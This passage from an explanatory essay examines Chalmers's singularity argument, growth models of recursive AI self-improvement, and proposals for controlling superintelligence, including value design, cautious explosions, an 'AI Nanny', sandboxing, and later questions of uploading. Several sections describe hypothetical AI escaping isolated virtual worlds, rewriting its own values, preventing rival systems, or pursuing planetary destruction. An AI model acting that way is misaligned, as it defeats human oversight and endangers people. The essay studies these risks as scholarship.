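Thorstad thinks artificial researchers would face the same difficulty, because it comes from the problems, not the people working on them. He grants that they would handle a large stock of knowledge, one cause of the decline, better than humans do.

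His third reason is bottlenecks. If engineers can speed up only nine-tenths of a process, the whole process can become at most ten times faster. Improving AI involves mining materials, building factories and generating electricity as well as thinking, and a delay in any of these can hold up the rest.

He also expects physical constraints to slow growth. Chips overheat if too much energy passes through them, and a new chip factory costs billions of dollars. When he wrote, the transistors in the best circuits were already only about ten atoms wide.

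The last reason is that intelligence seems to grow much more slowly than the hardware behind it. Besides chess and Go, Thorstad cites protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of oil reservoirs, where exponentially more computing power has also brought only linear gains. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had risen in proportion, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent in fifty years, which Thorstad expects many readers to find implausible.

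This last reason is the least relevant to Chalmers's thesis, which relates a machine's intelligence to its ability as a designer and makes no claim about transistors. It also depends on the choice of scale, as with the logarithmic chess rating. The point about ideas is much more damaging, because if each improvement in AI is harder to find than the one before, a machine 10% more intelligent may need all its extra intelligence just to maintain the old rate of progress.

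Thorstad regards the comparison with Turing as Chalmers's only real argument for proportionality. He objects that it is a single observation from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. A sceptic can accept that returns were high then and still expect them to fall.

He also accuses Chalmers of confusing intelligence with the capacity to design. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but much worse at designing computers. Chalmers could restate the example in terms of design capacity alone, as he does elsewhere in his article. But Turing's computers had no obvious design capacity, so the example would not show one good designer producing a better one. It is also unclear whether the gap between Turing and an average person was small.

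These criticisms seem right. The example shows that a little extra ability can sometimes make an invention possible, but Chalmers's argument requires this to happen dozens of times in a row.

### Months, decades or centuries?

Thorstad defines the singularity hypothesis as a claim about accelerating growth, and some of the claims he criticizes are much bolder than Chalmers's. In one model by Nick Bostrom, intelligence doubles in seven and a half months, grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Delays in building factories or finding ideas could easily make growth slower than that.

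Chalmers allows decades for the step from AI+ to AI++. If superintelligence again means a hundredfold increase, constant growth of about 17% a year would achieve it in thirty years, and about 5% a year in ninety. These rates are still very high for intelligence, and Chalmers's comparison with Turing gives no reason to expect them to last. Thorstad therefore removes most of the support for the amplification premise as Chalmers states it, but he does not show that the premise is false or claim that such growth is physically impossible.

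His case is weaker against the looser claim that superintelligence will come within a few centuries. Growth of 2% a year would be enough, and many fields of research have sustained exponential progress for long periods, though at a rising cost. But someone who relies on such slow growth no longer needs Good's mechanism, and is close to Hanson's view that ordinary progress will bring vast mental capacities.

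### The growth equation

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Toby Ord explains an equation that many economists use to discuss whether AI research could feed on itself:

dA/dt = k·Aʳ

Here *A* is the capability of AI, *k* is a constant, and dA/dt is the rate at which capability improves. The exponent *r* determines how that rate changes as capability grows. If *r* is 1, doubling capability doubles the rate. If *r* is below 1, the rate less than doubles, and if *r* is above 1, it more than doubles.

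Suppose capability starts at 1 and is growing by 10% a year at that moment, so that *k* is 0.1. Solving the equation for different values of *r* gives:

| *r* | Kind of growth | Time to a hundredfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Linear | 990 years |
| ½ | Quadratic | 180 years |
| 1 | Exponential | 46 years |
| 1½ | Hyperbolic, infinite after 20 years | 18 years |
| 2 | Hyperbolic, infinite after 10 years | 9.9 years |

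If every generation takes the same time and improves by the same percentage, growth is exponential (*r* = 1). When *r* is ½, returns diminish and growth is too slow for the amplification premise, yet capability still rises a hundredfold in under two centuries. Growth never stops completely under this equation, even if *r* is negative, which Ord points out is a feature of the simple formula. Chalmers's series of increases of 10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on has a ceiling, so no value of *r* describes it.

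A blog post from Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, discusses a different formula, in which the rate of improvement is proportional to the logarithm of intelligence, so growth is barely faster than linear. Its author, who had studied computational complexity theory, found it very plausible that machine design would show diminishing returns like those in chess, but did not claim to know.

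To see where *r* comes from, we can start with the economist Charles Jones's model of research:

dA/dt = δ·Lᴸᵃᵐᵇᵈᵃ·A¹⁻ᵇᵉᵗᵃ

*L* is the number of researchers and δ is their productivity. λ is at most 1, and is smaller if researchers duplicate one another's work. β is larger if ideas become harder to find more quickly. With a fixed number of researchers and any positive β, growth is slower than exponential, as Thorstad would expect.

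But suppose AI does the research, and let *A* now measure how efficiently AI uses computing power. A fixed stock of computers can then run twice as many artificial researchers whenever *A* doubles. *L* becomes proportional to *A*, and the exponents combine:

r = 1 + lambda − beta

Growth is faster than exponential whenever lambda is greater than beta. Ideas can keep getting harder to find, as long as the research workforce grows fast enough to make up for it.

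Thorstad's own figure for computer chips, an eighteen-fold increase in research effort from 1971 to 2014, shows how much this matters. At one doubling every two years, transistor counts doubled between 21 and 22 times in that period, so each doubling took only about 14% more effort than the last. If chips could do all the research, each doubling would supply 100% more researchers. With no duplication of work (lambda = 1), beta is about 0.19 and *r* is about 1.8.

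This shows that an eighteen-fold fall in research productivity is compatible with an explosion. It does not predict an explosion in chip technology, because chip research also needs laboratories and factories, and thousands of artificial researchers would surely duplicate some work. Evidence that ideas get harder to find would count against an explosion only if it showed that the difficulty grows faster than the workforce, and the evidence on chips does not show that.

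### "Rebooting the Singularity"

The philosopher Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Tom Davidson of Forethought Research developed this kind of reply to recent sceptics, including Thorstad, in *Rebooting the Singularity* (2025). They distinguish a weak version of the singularity hypothesis from a strong one, and argue that the weak version is nearly as worrying for AI safety, has much better arguments for it and is less vulnerable to the objections. They also defend the strong version with evidence of fast growth in machine learning, and present a mathematical model of the conditions for it.

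The distinction helps answer Thorstad, because refuting endless acceleration may not rule out a shorter, very disruptive burst of progress. It helps Chalmers less, because his amplification premise requires progress to continue until machines are as far beyond us as we are beyond mice, even if that progress doesn't accelerate.

The numbers behind the strong version are uncertain, and two analyses of the same data differ widely. For linear programming software, which is used for optimization, a draft of the paper put returns to research at 1.51, where anything above 1 favours an explosion. A reader pointed out that the source of that figure, a 2024 survey by Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho, also had a median estimate of only 1.08. Kirk-Giannini explained that he had meant to use the survey's simpler calculations because he distrusted its more complex model. (These values are lambda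 divided by beta, which differs from the exponent *r* but passes 1 at the same point.)

Kirk-Giannini also expected that doubling effective computing power would about double the supply of research labour. A reader objected that copies of an AI are identical, while each new human researcher brings different ideas and training. Kirk-Giannini replied that copies of a talented engineer could retrain and come up with new ideas, and that when a company keeps hiring humans, each new recruit is on average less talented. The reader accepted that a couple of copies might raise output roughly in proportion, but said that a company staffed entirely by copies of one researcher would share all of her blind spots. They disagree about lambda in the growth equation. If the reader is right, lambda could fall just as the workforce becomes enormous.

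### How long each generation takes

In the growth equation, progress is continuous, but AI improves in steps. Someone has to design, train and test a new system before it can help to build the next one. Ord calls the time this cycle takes the generation time, and argues that it matters more than it does in most models.

For example, if A grows continuously at a rate proportional to A², it reaches infinity at a definite date. If the same rule is applied in steps of equal duration, A still grows faster than exponentially but never reaches infinity, because only finitely many steps fit before any date and each adds a finite amount.

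Ord proves that capability reaches infinity in a finite time only if two conditions hold. The generation times must shrink fast enough that their sum is finite, and the improvements must add up without limit. The four-year speed explosion meets the first condition, because 2 + 1 + ½ + … adds up to 4. If generation times stop falling, capability cannot reach infinity in a finite time, however large the improvements are.

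Chalmers's argument does not depend on reaching infinity, so this result does not refute it. But it shows that the proportionality thesis leaves out how long each generation takes. With gains of 10% a generation, a hundredfold increase takes 49 generations. That is about four years if each generation takes a month, and 98 years if each takes two years. Proportionality could hold exactly in both cases, but 98 years hardly counts as "soon after". Chalmers addressed this with a separate premise that AI+ would run on much faster hardware than our brains.

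Faster thinking shortens only part of the time needed to produce each new generation of AI. Ord estimates that developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines takes decades, designing a better way to train a model takes months, and changing the software that surrounds a model can take seconds. He doubts that the fastest of these cycles can achieve much by themselves. He thinks it plausible that progress will speed up as AI takes over research, then settle into fast exponential growth when generation times stop falling, and finally level off.

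Fast exponential growth could be enough for Chalmers's argument. Ord notes that even if AI only made research ten times faster, without changing the shape of the growth curve, each year would bring a decade of progress.

Ord's analysis also partly answers the problem of scale. Replacing a measure with its logarithm can turn exponential growth into linear growth, but it can't change whether or when the measure reaches infinity. This doesn't help Chalmers, who needs to know whether machines will get far enough beyond us, because "a hundred times" means something different on each scale.

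### Will computing power run short?

AI research requires both ideas and the computing power to test them. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) asked what would happen if AI supplied unlimited thinking while the computing power for experiments stayed fixed. The answer depends on how easily thinking can replace experiments. Better thinkers might choose their experiments more carefully and run smaller ones. But if every idea eventually needs a test that uses a lot of computing power, extra thinkers will spend most of their time waiting for test results.

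Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how readily firms replace one input with another when relative prices change. If it is above 1, a shortage of experiments need not stop an intelligence explosion, which then depends on whether returns to research are high enough. If it is below 1, experiments limit progress, and an explosion would require ideas to become so much easier to find as the field advances that human researchers could have produced one without AI. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible.

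They estimated the elasticity from the spending and staffing of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages over this period, and the firms used far more of it per employee. Taken at face value, these data give an elasticity of 2.58, which would make researchers and computing power good substitutes.

But the largest AI models also grew, and useful experiments may have to grow with them. Whitfill and Wu therefore ran a second version that counts how many experiments a firm can run at close to the size of its largest AI models. The estimate fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra thinking is useless without extra experiments.

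The two versions lead to opposite conclusions about an explosion, and the data are too poor to decide between them. There are only 27 observations, each covering one firm in one year. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024, that every firm always used a third as much computing power for research as for training. If that ratio changed over time, the second estimate could be badly wrong. Another estimate for the same year is that OpenAI used about 90% of its research and development computing for experiments and only 10% for final training runs. The two figures may define research differently, but the gap between them shows how little outsiders know about this ratio, the most important quantity here.

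### What the measurements of 2026 show

By 2026, AI was doing a growing share of AI research, and laboratories had begun to publish figures about it. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) collected many of these figures and used them to estimate whether progress could keep accelerating without any growth in human labour or computing power.

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI. Past data suggest that gaining one point takes about 15% more algorithmic efficiency, which means doing the same work with correspondingly less computing power. Algorithmic efficiency and total research effort have both been roughly tripling each year, so 15% more efficiency takes about 15% more effort. For progress to sustain itself, a one-point gain therefore has to make AI research at least 15% more productive.

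Cunningham and colleagues put the actual figure at about 9% since the arrival of coding agents. On these numbers, each point gained produces about 0.6 of another point. One extra point from outside would bring a further 0.6, then 0.36 and so on, for a total of about 2.5 points. This is the same pattern as Chalmers's shrinking gains. But Cunningham and colleagues describe the calculation as very rough, and they see ample evidence that the 9% has been rising. They do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

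The 9% comes from reports of how much AI helps engineers, and those reports vary a great deal:

- Technical workers surveyed by the evaluation group METR reported gains in productivity of between 1.4 and 2 times.
- Anthropic's published assessment of its model Claude Mythos Preview gives a figure of roughly 4 times.
- Engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, according to Favaro and Clark.

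These figures leave little doubt that AI is speeding up parts of AI research, but they are much weaker evidence about whether design ability grows in proportion to intelligence. Engineers who produce eight times as much code do not necessarily make eight times as many discoveries, and people may misjudge how much a tool helps them. Most importantly, the thesis concerns how the benefit changes as machines become more intelligent, which a single measurement of today's benefit can't show.

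In the laboratories' own evaluations, recent models working alone generally beat people who had between 8 and 40 hours to work on an optimization problem, but they solved few complex debugging problems. Cunningham and colleagues therefore warn of "growth spurts", in which progress looks explosive for a while and then stalls. For example, if two necessary parts of training an AI each use half of the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them, then even reducing that part's computing use to nothing would only double the efficiency of the whole. Progress would then stall unless AI learned to improve the other part too.

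AI might also become excellent at research on algorithms, where it is easy to check whether a change has helped, without improving as much at other work. In Chalmers's terms, design capacity could explode while the abilities we care about lag behind. The thesis would then hold for a narrow kind of design ability, but that would not be enough for superintelligence.

Spending gives another way to estimate how much capability contributes to research. If laboratories spend efficiently, the contribution depends on the share of the research budget that goes to running AI researchers. Cunningham and colleagues cite older estimates of how far greater capability can substitute for having more AI researchers. Under those estimates, progress could sustain itself only if a laboratory spent at least half of its research budget on running them. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing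 devoted to internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months, but it did not give the share of its research budget spent on running AI researchers.

Ord shows that without strong assumptions about the form of the growth equation, measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion, because high returns may later fall and low returns may rise. Chalmers's more modest claim is somewhat easier to test, since it concerns a limited number of generations. The most direct test would be to have successive models do AI research with the same computing power and human help, and check whether each gain in capability produces a gain of similar size in the next model. Cunningham and colleagues call for a similar test, a randomized trial of how much extra capability adds to research productivity.

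## What could stop an intelligence explosion, and how did Chalmers think it should be handled?

Even if each generation of machines could design a much better one, something might keep that from happening. Chalmers called such things defeaters and considered them a more serious obstacle to a singularity than diminishing returns. They could arise before human-level AI exists or at either of the later steps. Situational defeaters are unfavourable circumstances, such as a disaster or a lack of resources. A motivational defeater occurs when people or machines could build more intelligent systems but don't want to, or want to stop others from doing so.

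### Disasters and shortages

Chalmers could not rule out an accident with nanotechnology, a disaster caused by AI systems themselves, or a world war that would end technological progress before anyone built AI.

Chalmers also noted that most feedback loops in nature stop when they run out of something, often energy. But he thought foreseeable supplies of energy would last for many generations of AI+, and that such systems would probably find new sources. He said much the same about money. His claim about energy is plausible if each generation needs about as much as the last. If each needs ten times as much, a supply a million times larger than the first generation's needs would last only six more generations.

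### Deciding not to build it

Chalmers thought that if anything prevented an intelligence explosion, it would most likely be the motives of people or of the machines themselves. As AI comes closer, most people might no longer want to build it, and governments might use laws, money or armed force to stop those who still do. He doubted that such measures could work indefinitely. The machines might also refuse to create successors, either because their designers gave them an aversion to doing so or because they see that a successor would not be in their interests. They might even prevent others from building more intelligent machines.

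He gave little argument for ranking these first, and one of his own footnotes contains evidence against doing so. When he discussed the subject with cadets and staff at West Point, the US military academy, somebody asked whether the armed forces or another part of the US government might try to prevent AI or AI+ because of the risks. The consensus was that they would not, since this would only make a foreign power more likely to develop it first. Chalmers concluded that there might be an arms race once governments understood what was at stake. AI+ would be risky for the United States, but the US government would see Chinese AI+, for example, as far riskier.

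Fear of a rival gives a government reason to continue only if it cannot get the rival to stop too. Suppose, using invented numbers, that officials think AI+ carries a 10% risk of disaster if built at home and a 30% risk if built by a rival. Stopping raises the risk to 30% if the rival goes ahead anyway, but reduces it to zero if the rival also stops.

In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel predicted that if the United States gave up AI and other dangerous technologies, China and Russia would most likely see this as an economic and political opportunity rather than an example to follow.

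The opinion of one room of cadets is weak evidence about governments, but competition seems to have had a similar effect on companies. AI laboratories must now decide how much of their own research to hand over to AI, which is close to the step that could start an explosion. OpenAI rapidly expanded AI coding in its own research, which suggests that it was not holding back at this step in 2026 but doesn't show what it would do with a system it believed to be dangerous. Neither disinclination nor prevention had stopped the research by late 2026.

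Someone who expects a singularity might reply that motivational defeaters can't last, because it takes only one AI+ strongly motivated to create greater ones. Chalmers thought this was probably right if that system came first, but if it came later, other AI+ systems might already be powerful enough to control it.

### Giving a machine the right values

Chalmers left open whether a singularity would be good or bad. He distinguished how good the resulting world would be for us and the people we care about from how good it would be from a neutral standpoint. If machines replaced humanity, that would be bad for us, but someone who thinks the value of a life depends on its intelligence and complexity might call it an improvement.

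Chalmers thought it might be useful to start cautiously, with AI that answers questions or carries out set tasks but has no goals of its own. He did not expect this stage to last, because someone would eventually build machines with abilities more like ours, if only by emulating brains. So he concentrated on the machines' values, a word he used broadly for their goals, desires and preferences.

Chalmers recommended first trying, if possible, to build AI based on humans, meaning emulated or enhanced brains, because such systems would probably keep the basic values of the people they came from. Their values would still differ somewhat, since an emulation that wants to survive may care more about other emulations than about biological people, and designers could widen these differences by altering the emulations. Human values are far from perfect, but we at least understand their faults well.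 He thought other kinds of AI might well arrive sooner, however, and that it was unrealistic to discourage all work on them.

Designers of non-human AI have to choose its values. Chalmers suggested human survival and well-being, obedience to human commands, and other things people care about, such as science, peace and justice. He warned that a machine whose goal is to fulfil human values might change our values to ones that are easier to fulfil, while a machine that values the same things as we do might compete with us for them.

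How people make the machine also matters. If they program it directly, they may be able to write its goals into it, for example as a utility function, which assigns each outcome a number for how desirable it is. If the machine learns or evolves, they control only the starting point and the process. They can reward or select certain actions, but this makes the machine tend to act in those ways without directly determining what it values. Chalmers found evolution especially worrying, because systems that have succeeded by reproducing are unlikely to defer to another species. Because today's AI learns, its designers face the harder problem of influencing its values indirectly.

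A machine that is indifferent to people could do as much harm as a hostile one, though the hostile one would probably act sooner. Chalmers imagined a powerful system that values scientific progress and is neutral about human existence. He thought we could not expect to survive alongside it in the long run, presumably because it would have no reason to leave us land or energy that it could use for research. If it valued human life only as one example of conscious or intelligent life, our prospects would be unclear at best.

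Even good values might not last through the whole series of machines. Chalmers gave the example of a crisis in which a system has to create a powerful successor at once to save the world, and has no time to get the successor's values right. The risk grows with the number of generations. Suppose again that superintelligence takes 49 generations. If each has a 99% chance of passing on the right values, and nobody corrects a failure, the chance that they survive all 49 is about 61%. At 95% a generation, it is about 8%.

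Yudkowsky and others therefore wanted AI with a mathematical proof that it and all its successors would keep certain benign values. Chalmers considered this an ideal to aim for, but thought it optimistic to expect such a proof for the first AI+. He suggested making the first generation's values as good as possible and letting those systems work out how best to preserve them. This seems reasonable if they are better than we are at the problem, but any error in the first generation would then be present in the systems solving it.

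### A cautious explosion, or a nanny

Chalmers also proposed slowing the process down. Designers could give the first AI and AI+ systems a strong aversion to creating further systems, study them, and only then decide whether to allow another generation, which would start with the same aversion. He also recommended running early systems in isolated virtual worlds. He thought this would make testing safer at first but would almost certainly fail to contain a superintelligence that tried to leave.

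Chalmers called the result a "cautious intelligence explosion" and admitted that it was far from foolproof. Studying each of the 49 generations for a year would also delay superintelligence by half a century, and a competitor who skipped the studies could pull ahead in that time. Chalmers recognized that financial and military competition might lead people to ignore any such constraint. Some might even choose destructive values on purpose. His worst case was a "singularity bomb", an AI+ with the goal of destroying the planet that creates ever more intelligent systems with the same goal until one succeeds.

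Goertzel proposed dealing with competitors by building a machine to stop them. His symposium commentary, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, starts from Chalmers's view that motivational defeaters are the most likely kind and suggests creating one deliberately. The "AI Nanny" would prevent a singularity, either forever or until people understood how to bring about a good one.

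In his magazine article of 2011, Goertzel described a machine about as far above humans as humans are above apes. It would have access to surveillance systems all over the world and control a huge number of robots. Its built-in goals would include:

- not changing those goals or rapidly increasing its own intelligence;
- preventing technologies that would threaten its ability to do its job;
- helping to end disease, involuntary death and scarcity;
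- avoiding actions that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about them;
- handing over control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years.

Goertzel disliked the idea of such an overseer but compared it to government, which he also considered unpleasant and necessary. He argued that nobody can halt technology, that it lets small groups do more and more damage, and that people are increasingly unable to monitor it. He also assumed that an overseer would be much easier to build than an AI that could be trusted to launch a good singularity.

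According to the online entry *nanny ai*, Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon disputed that last assumption, suggesting that making a nanny safe would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of making a superintelligence friendly. Goertzel argued that the two differ because a nanny does not have to keep its goals intact while radically redesigning itself. But it would still need the right goals at the start. Goertzel proposed instructing it to remain open to suggestions that it had misunderstood its goals, but admitted that it might misunderstand this instruction too.

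Chalmers found the proposal worth serious consideration but raised another difficulty, which is that a nanny is harder to build than an ordinary AI of the same intelligence. By the time there is a nanny at one level, somebody will probably have built an ordinary AI at the next level up, making the nanny obsolete. A worldwide project with far more resources than any other might avoid this, but he doubted that countries could coordinate so well. A single breakaway project could leave the world worse off than if nobody had tried.

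Goertzel argued that the nanny would notice early if someone tried to build a cleverer machine and would stop them, much as an intelligent person could when supervising a room full of chimpanzees. That may be true once the nanny is in charge, but Chalmers was worried about the years before. Goertzel accepted that installing the nanny would require either one party to act without everyone else's permission or the most powerful governments to cooperate much more closely. Governments that could cooperate that closely might also be able to restrict dangerous research themselves, which weakens Goertzel's claim that nobody can.

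### Hume, Kant and the morality explosion

Everything so far assumes that a machine's intelligence places no limits on its values. The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume held a view like this. He thought that we use reason to learn what is true and how to get what we want, but that a perfectly rational being could want anything. Immanuel Kant disagreed and thought some values are more rational than others.

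If Hume is right, designers can in principle combine any values with any level of intelligence. Their choice of values matters enormously, because reasoning will not lead a superintelligence with bad values to better ones. If Kant is right, a sufficiently intelligent machine might reject the values we gave it as irrational. This would make machines harder to control, but their own values might be better than ours. Kant also held that a fully rational being would be fully moral. Chalmers pointed out that an intelligence explosion might then bring a "morality explosion", and the resulting superintelligence would presumably be benign.

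Chalmers saw several weak points in that hopeful conclusion. Intelligence may not bring rationality in Kant's sense, especially if Kant had already built morality into what he meant by "rational". Values might also depend on intelligence in some way that has nothing to do with morality. Chalmers's own distinction between the two kinds of value exposes a further gap. If replacing humans with a better species could be good from a neutral standpoint, a perfectly moral machine might decide to do it, so a "supermoral" machine would not necessarily be safe for us.

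Awret found both views among the commentators. He called Schmidhuber's Gödel machines Kantian because they can rewrite their own values, even if they decide to rid the planet of conscious biological life. They are Kantian only in a weak sense, since they revise their values by reasoning but need not arrive at moral ones, and humans would lose control of them, as Chalmers feared. Awret also saw a Kantian element in the physicist Frank Tipler's claim that AI+ must be honest to do good science. But a machine could report its results honestly and still not care what happens to people.

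Chalmers leaned towards Hume but was not certain. Awret thought most AI researchers leaned the same way. Chalmers noted that engineers can build systems in which goals are separate from reasoning, at least on a small scale. It does not follow that every AI will work like that, that humans do, or that this is a good way to build AI. It seems safer to plan as though Hume were right, because taking great care over a machine's values may only waste some effort or delay an improvement if Kant is right, whereas if we rely on Kant and he is wrong, nothing will correct the mistake.

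### Whose values?

According to Awret, the writer Pamela McCorduck objected that human values are too varied for simple constraints such as giving machines "our" values. She also thought that an intelligence explosion was more likely to fail for structural reasons than because anyone chose to prevent it.

Her objection is a serious problem for Chalmers's longer list. Almost everyone is in favour of justice, but people disagree about what it requires, and a machine would have to act on some particular version. Telling it to fulfil human values in general doesn't help, because it would still have to decide between people whose values conflict. Chalmers did not address this when he replied to the commentaries on handling a singularity. The disagreement matters less for his more basic aim of human survival, since nearly everyone wants humanity to survive, and a machine could respect that wish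 without settling most other disputes.

### Law instead of shared values

Hanson found Chalmers's conclusion too weak to be interesting, and he saw less need to agree on values. He regarded the conflict between people and machines as a familiar one between generations. The young usually become more capable than the old and often abandon their elders' customs. But in rich countries the old still mostly receive what they were promised, because they can save while they are strong and the law protects their claims.

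Hanson therefore recommended strong legal enforcement of retirement and bequest contracts. People could use retirement contracts to provide for themselves once machines had overtaken them, and bequests to pay later generations to preserve loyalties that mattered to them. Compound interest would help, since money invested at 3% a year grows about 370-fold in two centuries. Hanson admitted that courts now enforce few such terms in bequests, because people dislike letting the dead control the living.

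A more powerful generation might refuse to pay. Hanson answered that contracts would also hold the machines' own society together. If machines shared a legal system with people, breaking their promises to us would risk weakening those contracts. He thought relying on shared law was much easier and safer than trying to prove that no future machine could have values we dislike.

Chalmers doubted that the comparison with generations would hold when the difference in power was so large. Humans might have too little to offer to make cooperation worthwhile, and the machines might have little reason to respect human law. He noted that when societies invaded indigenous ones, even broadly similar human values did not guarantee respect for existing legal arrangements. He had also argued in the target article that the machines' own laws might protect us no better than ours protect ants.

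Hanson's mechanism works only if machines cannot easily exclude humans from the laws they use among themselves. That is more plausible if many machines of similar power develop gradually inside human institutions than if one system suddenly becomes far more powerful than the rest. Old people can usually rely on the law partly because young people expect to grow old, but machines cannot expect to become human. Chalmers concluded that even Hanson's approach would require machines to have values within a suitable range. His criticism seems right, but people could pursue both good contracts and good values, and legal protection might matter a great deal if they got the values only roughly right.

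### Minds unlike ours

All these proposals treat the machines as somewhat like people, with aims to satisfy and interests to protect. Chalmers acknowledged that superintelligent systems might be too alien for such descriptions to be useful. In *Satori Before Singularity*, the AI researcher Murray Shanahan (2012) tried to describe one way they might differ from us.

Shanahan began with a person who realizes that everything they perceive might be an illusion. All they can be sure of is that they are thinking, and so they come to see themselves as a self cut off from the outside world. Shanahan called this the reflective condition, and thought it led people into philosophical puzzles about consciousness and survival that they can't escape by more argument. A "post-reflective" mind would have gone through these puzzles and given up the deep division between self and world that causes them. He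 found hints of this condition in the later work of Ludwig Wittgenstein and in Buddhism. (*Satori* is the Zen word for awakening.)

Shanahan suspected that evolution had made the sense of a separate self very hard for humans to overcome. A machine need not have this difficulty. He imagined a society of AIs that regularly split into several individuals and merge again, passing on their memories. Each individual would exist only briefly. These AIs could still study the world and tell appearance from reality, but the question "Will I survive?" would mean little to them.

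An enlightened, or "post-reflective", machine might have no wish to reproduce or improve itself. If every possible AI+ were like this, progress would stop there, and enlightenment would be a motivational defeater. Shanahan presented this only as a possibility. He acknowledged that machines might become superintelligent before they became post-reflective, and that dangerous AIs might never become so.

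Enlightenment might also fail to prevent an explosion because Shanahan's argument removes only selfish reasons for creating a successor. A machine that doesn't care about its own survival might still care about curing disease, and build a better machine to do it.

Chalmers remarked that Shanahan's superintelligent beings held the Wittgensteinian and Buddhist views that Shanahan himself found most attractive. He joked that, by the same reasoning, superintelligent systems would "certainly be dualists", since he was sympathetic to dualism. He thought it more likely that they would have philosophical insights nobody had anticipated.

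The mathematician Burton Voorhees considered how such systems might differ from us in their senses as well as their thinking. According to Awret, he explored what would follow if artificial senses improved exponentially. This is a useful addition, because a machine that perceived more than we do could learn things we would miss, even if it reasoned no better. Chalmers did not dispute the point. He hoped that minds far more intelligent than ours might make progress on questions that human philosophers have failed to answer, including the problem of consciousness.

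## Why does half the paper concern consciousness and survival?

Superintelligent machines might treat us well and still leave us with no important place in the world. Chalmers saw four possible futures for humans alongside such machines: extinction, isolation, inferiority and integration. He preferred integration, in which people become superintelligent too. In the long run this would probably mean moving from a brain to a computer, so he asked whether an uploaded person would be conscious and still be the same person. These questions take up about two-fifths of the article.

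The argument for an intelligence explosion does not depend on answers to questions about consciousness and survival, because Chalmers treats intelligence there as a matter of behaviour alone. He reprinted most of his discussion of these questions, without the case for a singularity, as the book chapter *Mind Uploading* (2014).

Questions about consciousness and survival matter to anyone deciding whether to welcome a singularity or how to treat the machines. Chalmers thought that switching off a simulated world full of conscious AI systems would be a form of genocide, although people could still slow the simulation down.

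### From integration to uploading

Chalmers ranked the four futures by how good they would be for us. Extinction is obviously bad. Under isolation, humans and machines have little or no contact, perhaps because one group lives in its own virtual world. He compared this to a society that closes itself off from progress elsewhere. Under inferiority, we share a world with machines that think enormously faster than we do. He doubted this would work, and thought it would make our lives much less significant. Inferiority might be more attractive if the machines valued our happiness above everything else, but he would still much rather be their equal.

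His case against inferiority is brief, and some readers will not share his preference. Plenty of people find their lives worthwhile although others far surpass them at everything they do. But Chalmers expected that anyone who does want to keep up with the machines would probably have to give up their biological brain entirely in the end. He described three ways to do this:

- **Destructive uploading.** Technicians freeze the brain, slice it into layers, record the neurons and connections in each layer, and load everything into a computer model. Many people expect this to be the first workable method.
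- **Gradual uploading.** A tiny robot attaches itself to a neuron and learns to imitate it. It then takes the neuron's place, perhaps passing the work by radio to a computer, and moves on to the next one until no neurons are left.
- **Nondestructive uploading.** A scanner records the brain in enough detail to copy it without harming it. In 2010 no such technology was in sight.

### Would an upload be conscious?

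A being is conscious if there is something it is like to be that being. Chalmers argued that we could know everything about a system's physical structure and still not know whether it is conscious. He used the philosopher Frank Jackson's example of Mary, a scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room. She knows every physical fact about colour vision but does not know what it is like to see red. We also have no "consciousness meter" with which to check whether a computer is conscious.

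Philosophers disagree about which physical systems are conscious. Biological theorists think only living things can be conscious. Functionalists think consciousness depends on how a system's parts affect one another, so a computer with the right organization could be conscious. Chalmers sides with the functionalists, although he is a dualist. He thinks consciousness is something beyond physical processes, but that it accompanies any process with the right organization, whether in neurons or in chips. He pointed out that although we have no idea how silicon could give rise to experience, we also have no idea how neurons do.

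Chalmers's main argument comes from his 1995 paper *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, which imagines replacing a person's neurons with silicon chips. (Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as the look of red.) Each chip responds to its neighbours exactly as the old neuron did, so the person's behaviour never changes. Three things could happen to the person's consciousness along the way.

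Consciousness could disappear suddenly as engineers replace a brain part by part. Suppose it vanishes when they replace a region that makes up 1% of the brain. They could have replaced that region a tenth at a time, and consciousness would then either fade over several steps or vanish at one of them. If it vanished at one step, they could divide that smaller piece by ten as well. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, so nine rounds of division lead from 1% of the brain to less than one neuron. For consciousness to disappear suddenly, replacing one neuron, or a part of one, would have to end full consciousness. Chalmers thought this extremely unlikely.

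Consciousness could also fade. Halfway through, the person might have visual experiences but no auditory ones, or might see only in black and white. Yet they would keep praising the music and describing the red of a tomato, and would apparently believe that nothing had changed. Chalmers found it implausible that someone whose mind works normally could be so wrong about their own experience. Bostrom had suggested that the *quantity* of consciousness might fall while its quality stayed the same. Chalmers answered that the amount of information in the experience must either fall gradually, which is fading again, or drop suddenly to zero.

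Chalmers concluded that the remaining possibility, that consciousness persists throughout, is by far the most plausible. He then used a similar thought experiment to argue that the experiences also stay the same in kind. In it, a switch swaps part of your brain for a chip that does the same job but supposedly gives you blue experiences instead of red ones. If someone flipped the switch back and forth, your experience would "dance" between red and blue, and you would never notice.

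Chalmers calls consciousness an "organizational invariant", which means that any two systems with the same causal organization have the same conscious states. Being a computer is also an organizational invariant, so a simulated computer is a computer. Wetness is not one, because it depends on what a thing is made of, so a simulated rainstorm is not wet. If Chalmers is right about consciousness, a good enough simulation of a conscious brain will be conscious.

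### How strong is the replacement argument?

The argument assumes that chips could do everything neurons do. Chalmers acknowledged this, and took Greenfield's and Plotnitsky's doubts to be about how hard this would be, not whether it is possible in principle.

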